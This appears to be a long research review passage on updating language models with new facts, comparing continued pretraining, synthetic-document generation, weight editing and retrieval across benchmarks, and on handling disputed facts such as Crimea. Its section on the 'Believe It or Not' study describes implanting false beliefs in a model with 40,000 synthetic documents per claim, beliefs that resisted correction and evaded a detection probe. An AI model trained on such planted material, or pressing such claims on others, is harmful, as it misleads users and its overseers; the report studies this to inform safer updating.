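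Their alternative avoids permanent changes. For each document, the program computes and stores in advance the weight change that would make the document more likely. When a question arrives, it retrieves the changes for the most relevant documents, applies them to a small set of added weights, and discards them after the answer. An earlier training stage makes these changes useful for answering questions as well as for reproducing text. The smaller model averaged 59.2 with this method, and 63.4 when it also had the retrieved text in its context. A fine-tuned model with ordinary retrieval averaged 53.5. The method keeps retrieval's main advantage, that removing a document removes its effect, but it still depends on finding the right document.

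### How much of the gain is new knowledge?

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last training crawl. Scores on these questions also rose for five of six models, with an average gain of 0.028 across all six. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised articles. The rise also suggests that much of the 0.043 gain on the main questions did not come from reading about the events.

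Their experiment with repeated updates suggests the same. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on three half-years of text in order. After the first round, which covered only the first half of 2024, the model's score on events from the first half of 2025 had already risen from 0.507 to 0.566, over 70% of its total rise after all three rounds. Its score on events from the first half of 2024 rose by only 0.024. Perhaps the model got better at this kind of question, or learned background that made later events easier to predict. Either would be useful, but wouldn't show that the model had learned the facts a maintainer chose.

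Encouragingly, after three rounds of updates, the score on events before the cutoff was 0.535, compared with 0.536 at the start, and the scores on newer events were close to those from a single training run on all the text.

A test can also fail to detect what a model has learned. *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) examined small models that other researchers had trained further on new tweets every quarter. On seven tasks, such as recognising irony and hate speech, the newest model averaged about one point lower than the 2019 model. But the test tweets were all older than the first model's training text, so the tasks didn't require recent knowledge. To judge whether an update worked, the maintainer needs questions whose answers have changed.

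### Repeating the later stages of training

Developers usually apply continued pretraining to the base model, before it becomes an assistant, so they have to repeat post-training afterwards. Öncel and colleagues tested whether the new knowledge survives post-training, using Tulu 3, a public set of example conversations and preferences. After training on the conversations alone, OLMo2-7B answered 52% of later true-or-false questions correctly without the update and 57% with it. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, helped the updated OLMo2-7B but slightly hurt the updated Llama-3.1-8B.

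The updated models seem to keep most of their general ability. For every model at its chosen settings, the average over thirteen tests stayed within one percentage point of the original, although the OLMo 2 models lost about six points or more on a test of common sense. None of the thirteen tests measures whether an assistant still refuses dangerous requests or protects private data. Either the new web text or the repeated post-training could affect these behaviors, so an updated model needs the same safety tests as a new one.

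### Why one mention is seldom enough

A model often cannot recall a fact it has read in training. Next-word training rewards the model for predicting a sentence in one particular wording, so a model that has read "Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer" may still fail when a question begins with Starmer. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied examples per fact. A change at a small charity may produce only one article, compared with thousands for a change of prime minister.

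Repeating the same text does not solve this. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and it then answered questions about them less accurately than before. Training on paraphrases helped, but adding more of them soon made little difference.

Their program, EntiGraph, creates more varied text by having a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document. With the document included in its prompt, the model then writes a new text about how each pair or group of three is related. Twenty items form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of text. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on them, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the articles, up from 39.5%. With retrieval, the original model scored 60.4% and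 the trained model 62.6%.

The program adds no information to the source, so it may seem odd that it helps. The researchers explain this with a simple model. A document may link A to B in one place and B to C in another, without ever linking A to C. A synthetic text can state that link directly. If each new text has a chance $a$ of covering a given link, the chance that the link is still missing after $t$ texts is $(1-a)^t$. With $a = 1/1{,}000$, it is 37% after 1,000 texts and 5% after 3,000. Averaging over links with different chances gives

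$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1-a_k)^t\Big),$$

where $p$ is the share of links that the source states, $C$ sets how much rewriting can add, and $\mu_k$ is the share of links with chance $a_k$. The curve rises quickly, then flattens, and it never goes above what a reader could deduce from the source. If no document names the prime minister's spouse, no amount of rewriting will supply the name.

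Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to study each document. It might propose a timeline, a quiz or an analogy, and then write it. They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using about four billion words of training text each time:

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
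| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No training, right document in context | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Active Reading did nearly as well as putting the document in the model's context on the Wikipedia questions, but much worse on the financial ones, many of which also need calculation or reasoning. The test favoured training because the model trained only on documents that contained the answers. When the researchers added other Wikipedia articles, up to almost 2% of the encyclopedia, recall fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. Training settings that work for a hundred documents may therefore need retuning for a hundred thousand.

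In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues' *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model learns to write better material for its own training. It writes several sets of implications of a passage, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set. They then reward the model for the sets whose copies best answer questions about the passage. This raised accuracy when answering without the passage from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own text worked better than text by GPT-4.1, a larger model. However, each set requires its own small training run. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), also lets the model write the instructions for producing the material.

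*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which is meant to make new facts usable in reasoning. Each new fact is placed in a short story, and questions are generated that need the fact as an intermediate step. A copy of the model with access to the story answers them, and the model in training, which usually lacks the story, learns to match the copy's probabilities. On questions joining two or three new facts, Qwen3-32B scored 36.5% after plain fine-tuning and 71.9% with this method. Learning from the copy accounted for most of the improvement, since it gave 62.5% even with only simple questions.

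A model that writes synthetic training text should always have the source document in its context. Otherwise, a model with an old cutoff could fill the new training set with the facts the maintainer wants to replace.

### When new facts lead to invented answers

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less truthful about other things. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new knowledge can increase hallucination, meaning confident statements that are false. A common explanation is that a model repeatedly trained to state things its existing knowledge does not support may start doing the same on questions the training did not cover.

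The amount and variety of the text seem to matter. Yang and colleagues asked their trained models to summarise articles from memory. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more true and important points, with only a small rise in false ones. It also made fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases. Varied text may reduce false claims because the model learns the facts instead of only learning to sound knowledgeable.

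These summaries were of articles in the training set, so they don't show what happened to the rest of the model's knowledge. To check that, a maintainer can ask the model, before and after the update, about invented people and about events later than the new text. If the updated model declines fewer of these questions, it has become too willing to answer.

### How firmly a model holds a taught fact

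Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims. They used 24 claims, from believable ones (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to absurd ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law). The first two methods were a persuasive system prompt and AlphaEdit. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook pages from a world where the claim was true. They then used LoRA to train Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

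The researchers then tested whether the model used each claim without being asked about it. For the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe a bakery's safety rules and estimate its maintenance budget. Both the prompt and the documents affected such answers. AlphaEdit did poorly, but the test did not suit it because the researchers had to break each detailed story into short statements.

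When the researchers told a model that it had been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against the claim, a model given the claim in its prompt often gave it up. A model trained on documents stating the claim usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. The absurd claims held up less well. A model taught the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

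The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to separate true statements from the planted false ones. It caught most of the planted claims, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Maintainers add news more often than any other kind of fact, so these misses are good evidence that documents can teach an update thoroughly. True updates should be even easier to teach, since they don't conflict with the rest of the world.

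Variety in the training documents again mattered. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to answer direct questions, but indirect uses, such as the oven code, improved greatly with more kinds of document. Most claims needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one small model and $16 with a cheaper one, so 10,000 would cost roughly $4 to $20. At 10,000 documents per fact, writing the documents for a thousand separate facts would cost roughly $4,000 to $20,000, not including training.

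Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had no strong effect on the model. A large set of false pages could therefore teach a model as effectively as true ones, which is a reason to check sources before training rather than after. An error that a model has learned firmly is also harder to correct with a line in the system prompt.

Training on so many documents about one subject makes the model mention it where it doesn't belong. For example, a model taught about a drug for a nerve disease brought it up in career advice. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict, but neither eliminated it.

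### What retraining costs

Leading developers don't seem to publish how often they train a new base model or what each one costs. Their models' cutoff dates are only weak evidence of how often, because a later date could come from continued pretraining rather than a new base model.

Open models allow a rough calculation. The usual estimate of training compute is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6ND,$$

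where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion weights and saw about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An update on 6 billion tokens, like those by Öncel and colleagues, takes about $2.9 \times 10^{20}$, or one part in 2,500. Suppose that a processor manages $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The original training would then cost about $2.5 million and the update about $1,000. Neither figure includes failed runs, staff, post-training or safety tests. For the update, those would probably cost far more than the training itself.

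Full retraining still has advantages over smaller updates. It lets a developer change the model's design or the way it splits text into tokens. It is also the most dependable way to remove the influence of a source, such as a retracted paper, because the new model can be trained without it. In TiC-LM, the model retrained on all the data also scored slightly higher on general tests, at 50.6% against 49.3% to 50.1% for the replay runs.

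## How the three methods compare on the same changing facts

Researchers usually test a new updating method on facts and questions they chose themselves, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable. In a direct comparison, they give every method the same facts and ask the same questions afterwards.

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues made an early comparison of retrieval and continued pretraining. They had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the cutoffs of the three models they tested. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly without help, 50.4% after continued pretraining on the articles, 58.8% after training on ten paraphrases of each passage, and 87.5% with retrieval. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after training on the original articles.

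Retrieval was easy here because every question came from a single passage in the store. The training was also basic by later standards. Active Reading, which generates much more varied training material, has since come close to retrieval on Wikipedia questions.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, ran a far larger comparison. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, comes from Wikidata snapshots taken between February and July 2024. A program compared each snapshot with the one before and kept the triples that were new or changed, except those whose subject and property had more than one value. A language model then turned the remaining triples into 506,035 question-answer pairs.

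Many of these updates do not reflect changes in the world. For example, "Which continent is Krasnodar a part of?" is presumably in the set because an editor entered the fact in 2024, though it was already true. Only 10,409 of the questions have a date. The five models, with seven or eight billion weights each, scored about 45% before any updating. That is hard to reconcile with the 82% of questions that the paper counts as unsolved, though scoring that gives partial credit, as teacher forcing does, could explain the gap.

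The researchers applied the updates in order, in eight rounds. ROME and MEMIT, which edit the weights directly, collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in a copied matrix, lasted longer, but in the detailed results for Llama 2 7B it had sunk back to its starting accuracy by about 10,000. The other methods got through the whole set. These are their scores, averaged over the five models:

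| Method | Update question | Reworded | Two facts joined | Neighbouring fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4% | 43.3% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| LoRA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 47.4% | 55.7% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 48.6% | 54.1% |

Merging means that after each round the researchers averaged the old and new weights,

$$w_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\, w_{\text{old}} + 0.25\, w_{\text{new}},$$

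and started the next round from the result. Plain LoRA was ahead for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined, while the merged version kept working to the end. The choice of settings mattered a good deal. Plain LoRA with larger added matrices (rank 64 instead of 4) was less stable and wrecked Mistral 7B altogether.

The last column deserves a closer look, since neighbouring facts were supposed to stay the same. With retrieval the score rose by 9 points, although nothing in the weights had changed. Probably the retrieved question-answer pairs showed the model what form of answer the test expected. Merged LoRA gained 11 points on the same questions, perhaps because it had learned the format too. If so, as little as 7 of its 18-point gain on the update questions may come from new facts. (This is a rough estimate, because some of the neighbouring facts may have been updates themselves.)

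Retrieval scored 97% when the test repeated stored questions, which the search could match exactly because the store held the question-answer pairs themselves, indexed by question. Accuracy was still 84% on reworded questions and 73% on questions that a language model had rewritten in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a philosopher. Answering took at most twice as long as before. As the store grew, reworded questions about the earlier rounds became harder because the search had to pick two entries for the model's context from a larger number of similar ones.

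The editing methods in this study all date from 2024 or earlier. They don't include AlphaEdit, UltraEdit or the corrected form of fine-tuning that later did very well as an editing method. MEMIT's collapse over a long sequence of edits doesn't rule out using it for one large batch, which is how it has handled 10,000 edits in other work.

### Old answers that are still right

After an update, a model should still be able to say who held a post last year. Liu and colleagues, who built the timeline system Chronos, tested this with 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, on subjects such as company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. They wrote one question from each fact, 218 that need several dates for one subject, and 59 that combine facts about different subjects. Another 111 questions concern events before 2024. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

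| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 46.8% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| LoRA | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% |
| Repeated search | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.2% | 32.2% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

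ROME and MEMIT made the model worse, and WISE left it almost unchanged. When the researchers asked the WISE-edited model who was the world's richest person on each of five dates in the first half of 2024, it named Elon Musk every time, which was correct for two of the dates. The test is hard on editors because they are designed to replace a value, and here the model had to keep every value along with its date. But users do ask about the past, and a maintainer who edits in a new prime minister will usually want the model to still be able to name the previous one.

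With LoRA, the model learned most of the single-date answers. It improved little on questions about several dates, so it seems to have learned the facts individually without being able to relate them to each other. Its score on events before 2024 also fell by 11 points.

GPT-4o answered 61.3% of the pre-2024 questions correctly without help but only 9.9% with plain retrieval, because it was instructed to use only the retrieved facts and the store begins in January 2024. For example, one question asks who was the richest person in March 2014. GPT-4o may well have been able to answer Bill Gates from memory, but it was restricted to the retrieved entries, which were from 2024 and 2025.

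The instructions for repeated search support this explanation. They let the model answer common-sense questions directly but made no such exception for old facts. With these instructions, GPT-4o scored 69.9% on common sense and 7.2% on events before 2024.

GPT-4o's score on the older facts recovered to 64.0% with Chronos, which has the model recall earlier events from its weights, but dropped to 6.3% when the researchers removed that step. On questions about several subjects, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with Chronos and 25.4% with plain retrieval. A maintainer who only wants to protect older facts could try a simpler method that Liu and colleagues did not test: telling the model what period the store covers and letting it answer from memory outside that period.

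The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because each single-date question came from one short entry in a store of only 513. Chronos also needs at least four model calls per question, while plain retrieval needs one. There are only 59 questions about several subjects, so each answer is worth 1.7 percentage points and small differences in that column mean little.

### From recalling a finding to using it

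Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, asked whether an updated model can use a new fact or only repeat it. They took their facts from HemOnc.org, a curated database of cancer treatments. Each fact records whether one treatment did better than another, worse, or no differently for a particular cancer, stage of treatment and outcome. They applied 283 findings published from 2025 onwards in 48 weekly batches, with a median of four findings per batch. They tested 12 methods on five models, two of them adapted for medicine, each with four or eight billion weights.

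After each batch, they asked about the new findings in several ways. Suppose the finding is that the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for colon cancer. The update question is how FULV compares with IFL, and the reversed question is how IFL compares with FULV. For the open comparison, the model writes a summary of the two. Finally, the model recommends a treatment for colon cancer from a prompt that names neither combination.

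The table shows the average change in each score across the five models, in percentage points. MEMOIR is the editing method that stores its edits in an added matrix.

| Method | Update question | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Further training (three LoRA methods) | +59.4 | +46.6 | +24.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
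| Keyword retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The paper's text gives lower gains from further training, 49 points on the update question and 19 on the reversed one, but its detailed results average out to the figures above. With either set of figures, further training carried over best to the reversed question. Even that gain may overstate what the models learned. In the full benchmark, 43% of the findings are "no difference", which makes the answer to the reversed question the same as the original, so a model can get it right without understanding the comparison.

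No updating method improved the recommendations. The scoring makes this less damning than it sounds, because a recommendation that mentions neither treatment gets a neutral score of about 50%, and the models started at 47%. There are often many reasonable treatments for a condition, and learning that one is inferior to another need not change which of them a model suggests. (GPT-4o did the scoring. Its marks correlated with those of two clinicians at 0.83 on open comparisons and 0.64 on recommendations.)

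Models given further training lost much of what they had gained as the weeks went by. With SEEKR, a LoRA method with replay, the model scored 51 points above its starting level on the current week's findings but only 30 points above it on earlier ones. With LoRA and merging, the gains were 39 and 16 points. Merging did much better in WikiBigEdit, where the model hardly forgot. This may be because the model here was trained on four findings at a time instead of tens of thousands, and so small a batch can pull it towards whichever answers the batch contains.

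The side effects differed even more. On a broad set of tests outside medicine, MEMIT lowered scores by 26–39% and AlphaEdit by 53–82%, depending on the type of ability, while the LoRA methods lowered them by less than 6%. With the LoRA methods, accuracy on neighbouring facts barely changed in four of the five models but fell by 21 to 31 points in the fifth, a medical version of Llama 3. An average over models would hide this drop, so a maintainer should repeat such tests on the model they run.

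MEMOIR looks good in the table, but it was slow to use. Like GRACE and WISE, it changes how the model computes its output, and it could not run on the fast serving software used for most other methods. Answering all the questions about one finding took 100 to 500 seconds with these three methods and roughly 2 to 10 seconds with most of the others.

### Why the studies disagree about retrieval

Retrieval easily beats the other methods in WikiBigEdit but barely helps in MedKIT. Much of the difference comes from what the retrieval store contained. WikiBigEdit's store held the test questions with their answers. Liu and colleagues used one-line facts that directly stated the answer to a single-date question. In MedKIT, the system had to find the right abstract among thousands of reports on cancer trials, many about the same drugs, and work out which treatment had done better.

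MedKIT contains a check on this explanation. One of its 12 methods, IKE, also uses retrieval, but it looks up stored updates instead of abstracts and shows them to the model as worked examples. IKE gained 51 points on the update question, compared with 11 for searching the abstracts. It gained nothing when questions were reworded, whereas WikiBigEdit's store still worked well. MedKIT's questions differ mainly in the names of drugs and diseases, so a reworded question may have resembled another stored update more than its own.

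The keyword search put the right abstract among its top three results for 40% of the update questions. A search based on embeddings managed 27%. The researchers also measured what happened when they gave the models the right abstract every time. If the wrong abstracts neither help nor harm, the expected gain from retrieval is

$$\text{expected gain} = \text{share found} \times \text{gain when supplied}.$$

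The calculation for keyword search comes out like this:

| Question | Right abstract found | Gain when supplied | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 40% | 27.6 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Reworded | 49% | 19.0 | 9.3 | −0.6 |
| Reversed | 40% | 23.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Open comparison | 32% | 18.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Recommendation | 0% | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The share of abstracts found explains the whole result for the update question. It also explains the result for the recommendations, where the question names no treatment and the search had almost nothing to match. The three rows in between are harder to explain. The search found the right abstract more often for reworded questions than for the originals, but the models gained nothing. Irrelevant abstracts may have misled them, but then the same should have happened with the update question. Poor search is therefore a large part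 of the problem in MedKIT, but probably not all of it.

The models also had trouble reading the abstracts they were given. Their score on the update question rose from about 35%, roughly chance with three possible answers, to about 63% with the right abstract. They reached about 95% in another version, which seems to have supplied the finding itself instead of the abstract. Thede and colleagues report that having the correct evidence in context added 20 to 50 points across all the question types. They play down the effect on open-ended questions in one passage of their appendix, but their detailed results show gains of 36 to 47 points on recommendations when the models had the abstract. Part of that gain must come from the abstract naming the treatments that the scoring looked for.

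A maintainer's choice of store therefore matters as much as the choice of method. A maintainer can turn each new trial into a short dated statement ("FULV inferior to IFL, colon cancer, disease-free survival") and keep the abstract as its source. The maintainer then does the difficult reading once, before any user asks, and the search has a shorter text to match and the model has less to misread. However, somebody has to check the statements.

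### Questions that join two facts

Neither retrieval nor training did well in WikiBigEdit when a question required two updated facts. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires two facts from Wikidata, that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The search found the first fact for fewer than half of such questions, the second less often still, and both for only 10%. Even when given both facts, the models answered about as well as when given only the first.

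Repeated search should suit this kind of question better. In the study by Liu and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o's score on questions about several subjects from 25.4% to 45.8%, which is still well below Chronos's score.

A comparison from January 2026 seems at first to contradict all this. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three models with seven billion weights on multi-hop questions about events of 2024:

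| Model | No update | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled every score, and training on questions did even better. But a language model had written each question from a single 200-token passage, so one successful search could return everything needed to answer it, whereas in WikiBigEdit the two facts were separate entries.

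The lead of the models trained on questions and answers is harder to trust. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages, so the training had probably covered many of the facts in the test. Yang and colleagues also gave these models an output layer for choosing among the four options, which the retrieval models lacked. The result suggests that question-and-answer training can work well when the maintainer knows what users will ask, but it is weak evidence about questions that nobody anticipated.

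### Small models and old ones

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are small, and those that were updated have between four and eight billion weights. The larger models are old. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study by Liu and colleagues, dates from 2024. None of the comparisons tests a current frontier model with live web search against editing or further training on the same facts.

MedKIT comes closest, with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. Given the right abstract, it used the evidence better than Llama 3.1 8B did. But on the questions with fixed answers, switching to the stronger model helped less than supplying the right abstract. A better model is therefore unlikely to make up for a search that misses the document, unless it also searches better, for instance by noticing that an abstract is about the wrong stage of the disease and trying again. MedKIT's small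 models did poorly at this. When allowed to write and refine their own queries, they found more of the right abstracts but still mixed up trials and treatment settings.

Stanford HAI's February 2026 test on same-day news shows how well retrieval now works in finished products, but it did not compare them with edited or retrained models. Outsiders could run that comparison on closed models only through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. *FineTuneBench* (2024) used one dataset to test how well several of these services add new knowledge, but the models it tested are now about two years old.

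Some of the findings probably depend more on model size than others do. Current models should be much better at combining two retrieved facts and at reading an abstract, so the low scores on those tasks are probably out of date. The drop on older facts came from an instruction, so a stronger model that follows instructions closely could fail in the same way.

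## Handling facts that are disputed

Tests of updating methods usually mark each answer against a single correct one, but some questions have no single correct answer because good sources disagree. A maintainer then has to work out why the sources disagree before deciding what the model should say.

### Four reasons why sources disagree

| Reason | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sources have different dates | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Three pages give 35, 37 and 38. | The newest figure, with its date |
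| The question is ambiguous | Who has the biggest airport? Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta has the most passengers. | Both, with the measure behind each |
| Competent sources disagree about the facts | Does fasting help people with diabetes? | The competing findings, and how strong the evidence is for each |
| The dispute is political or legal | Which country does Crimea belong to? | Who controls it, who claims it and who recognises each claim |

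The first three examples come from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which sorts conflicts between search results by cause. It also has a category for misinformation. A dispute over sovereignty would fall into its category for conflicting opinions and research findings, but it helps to separate sovereignty disputes from disputes over research findings. A large trial could settle the question about fasting, but no new measurement will settle who owns Crimea, because Russia and Ukraine agree that Russian forces took the peninsula in 2014 and disagree about whether that gave Russia any right to it.

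A maintainer has to keep the facts about a dispute up to date, just like any other facts. For a disputed territory, these include who controls it and which governments recognise each claim to it.

### Rival claims in Wikidata

Wikidata allows several values for one property, so rival claims can stand side by side. A qualifier, "statement disputed by", names whoever rejects a claim. An entry for Crimea that uses it could look like this:

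```
Crimea (Q7835)
  country (P17): Ukraine
    rank: normal
    start time (P580): 24 August 1991
    statement disputed by (P1310): Russia
    reference
      stated in (P248): UN General Assembly Resolution 68/262
  country (P17): Russia
    rank: normal
    start time (P580): 18 March 2014
    statement disputed by (P1310): Ukraine
    statement disputed by (P1310): UN General Assembly
    reference
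      stated in (P248): treaty of accession, 18 March 2014
```

The March 2014 resolution affirmed Ukraine's borders and called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Neither statement has an end date, because neither government has given up its claim.

The ranks matter a great deal here. With both statements at normal rank, a default query returns Ukraine and Russia with no hint that they are rivals, as it would for a mountain on the border between two countries. If editors mark Ukraine as preferred, the same query returns only Ukraine. To see the dispute, a maintainer has to query the full statements:

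```
SELECT ?country ?rank ?disputer {
  wd:Q7835 p:P17 ?st .
  ?st ps:P17 ?country ; wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?st pq:P1310 ?disputer }
}
```

For the entry above, this gives one row for Ukraine and two for Russia, because two parties dispute Russia's claim. A claim with an empty last column may still be disputed, since editors may not have added the qualifier.

Benchmarks built from Wikidata tend to lose the information that a fact is disputed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of how many facts a model holds, reports that Loaita Cay was listed under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it, and that Cape Plaka, in Crimea, was listed under Ukraine. It dropped some of these questions, including the one about Loaita Cay, and accepted Wikidata's choice for others. WikiBigEdit and the graph of facts by Zhang and colleagues generally leave out questions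 with several valid answers. That makes automatic marking possible, but a good score on these benchmarks doesn't show a maintainer how an updated model handles disputes.

### How Wikipedia weighs the views

Wikipedia articles are written in prose, so editors can say who holds each view. Under the site's neutrality policy, they should describe disputes without taking sides and give each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable published sources. An article can therefore report that Russia governs Crimea and that most governments that have taken a position regard it as Ukrainian, while giving much less space to a theory held by only one historian.

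In an essay from the series *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, objects to the weighting of views. His January 2002 draft of the policy told editors to represent all sides fairly and not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The current version asks for fair and proportionate coverage instead. The worry is that the choice of sources can bias proportionate coverage, because whoever decides which newspapers and journals count as reliable also largely decides which views get space.

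The usual reply is that equal treatment misleads readers too. If an article on vaccines gave as much room to the claim that they cause autism as to the evidence against it, readers would think researchers were evenly split. Other people can also check a claim's standing in published sources, which they can't do with an editor's private judgement. The reply works well for scientific questions, where sources earn their standing partly by being right. It works less well for sovereignty disputes, because a country with a large press and many universities produces more published sources whatever the merits of its claim.

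A model's maintainer makes the same choice when deciding which sites to index or train on, but usually has no public page where anyone can object.

### Why weight editing suits disputes badly

A weight edit installs one value for a subject. Suppose a maintainer tries to add both claims about Crimea with MEMIT, the editor that fits a batch of new facts together. Both have the same subject, so they have the same key $k$, but they need different values, $v_U$ for Ukraine and $v_R$ for Russia. Whatever output $u$ the layer gives for that key, the total squared error is

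$$\lVert u - v_U \rVert^2 + \lVert u - v_R \rVert^2 = 2\left\lVert u - \tfrac{v_U + v_R}{2} \right\rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \lVert v_U - v_R \rVert^2 .$$

Because the last term is fixed, the best the program can do for the two claims is the midpoint between the values. The midpoint might make both names fairly likely, but it does not encode that two governments disagree, or which government makes which claim.

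Even compatible facts interfere with each other in this way. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate fell to 46% when a batch contained five facts about the same subject. Computing the values for those facts jointly kept the rate at 98%. This works for a person's birthplace and employer, which can both be true, but not for two conflicting answers to the same question.

Including the attribution in the edit prompt, as in "According to Russia, Crimea belongs to", is likely to have little effect with ROME, the single-fact editor, because ROME averages its key over random opening texts. This is an inference from how the method works, but it fits the tests with negated sentences, in which edited models often gave the new answer even after "is not".

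Research on editing mostly uses "conflict" to mean something other than a dispute over facts. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the old answer, which is appropriate when that answer names a former prime minister but not when it is a rival claim that still stands. *MuEdit* (2026) measures how much groups of edits interfere with one another, and places each new group where it interferes least with its neighbours in the sequence. *LOKA* (2026) spreads updates over several memory units but retrieves only the most relevant unit for each question, so rival claims stored in different units would not be retrieved together.

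When a fact is disputed, a maintainer can put the full record in the model's context, including both claims and who holds each. Further training can also work if the training documents say who holds which view.

### When retrieved pages conflict

Retrieval can supply both sides of a dispute, but the model may still report only one. Cattan and colleagues tested this with 458 questions, each paired with about nine pages, mostly from Google searches. Two annotators labelled the type of conflict and resolved their disagreements, then a third reviewed the result. Only five questions involved misinformation, probably because search engines rank such pages lower.

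The researchers then checked whether models answered in the way that suited each type. These are the results for their best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on:

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Model told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false page | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
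| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

When opinions conflicted, the model often gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. The cited pages supported about 96% of its factual sentences, so a program that only checks whether each link supports its sentence would pass most of these one-sided answers.

Asking the model to name the type of conflict before answering doubled the score in the last row, but also led to a little needless hedging where the pages agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked the answers, including its own, but its marks agreed with those of human judges on 89 of 100 answers. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) examines whether sorting conflicts into Cattan and colleagues' categories requires a language model.

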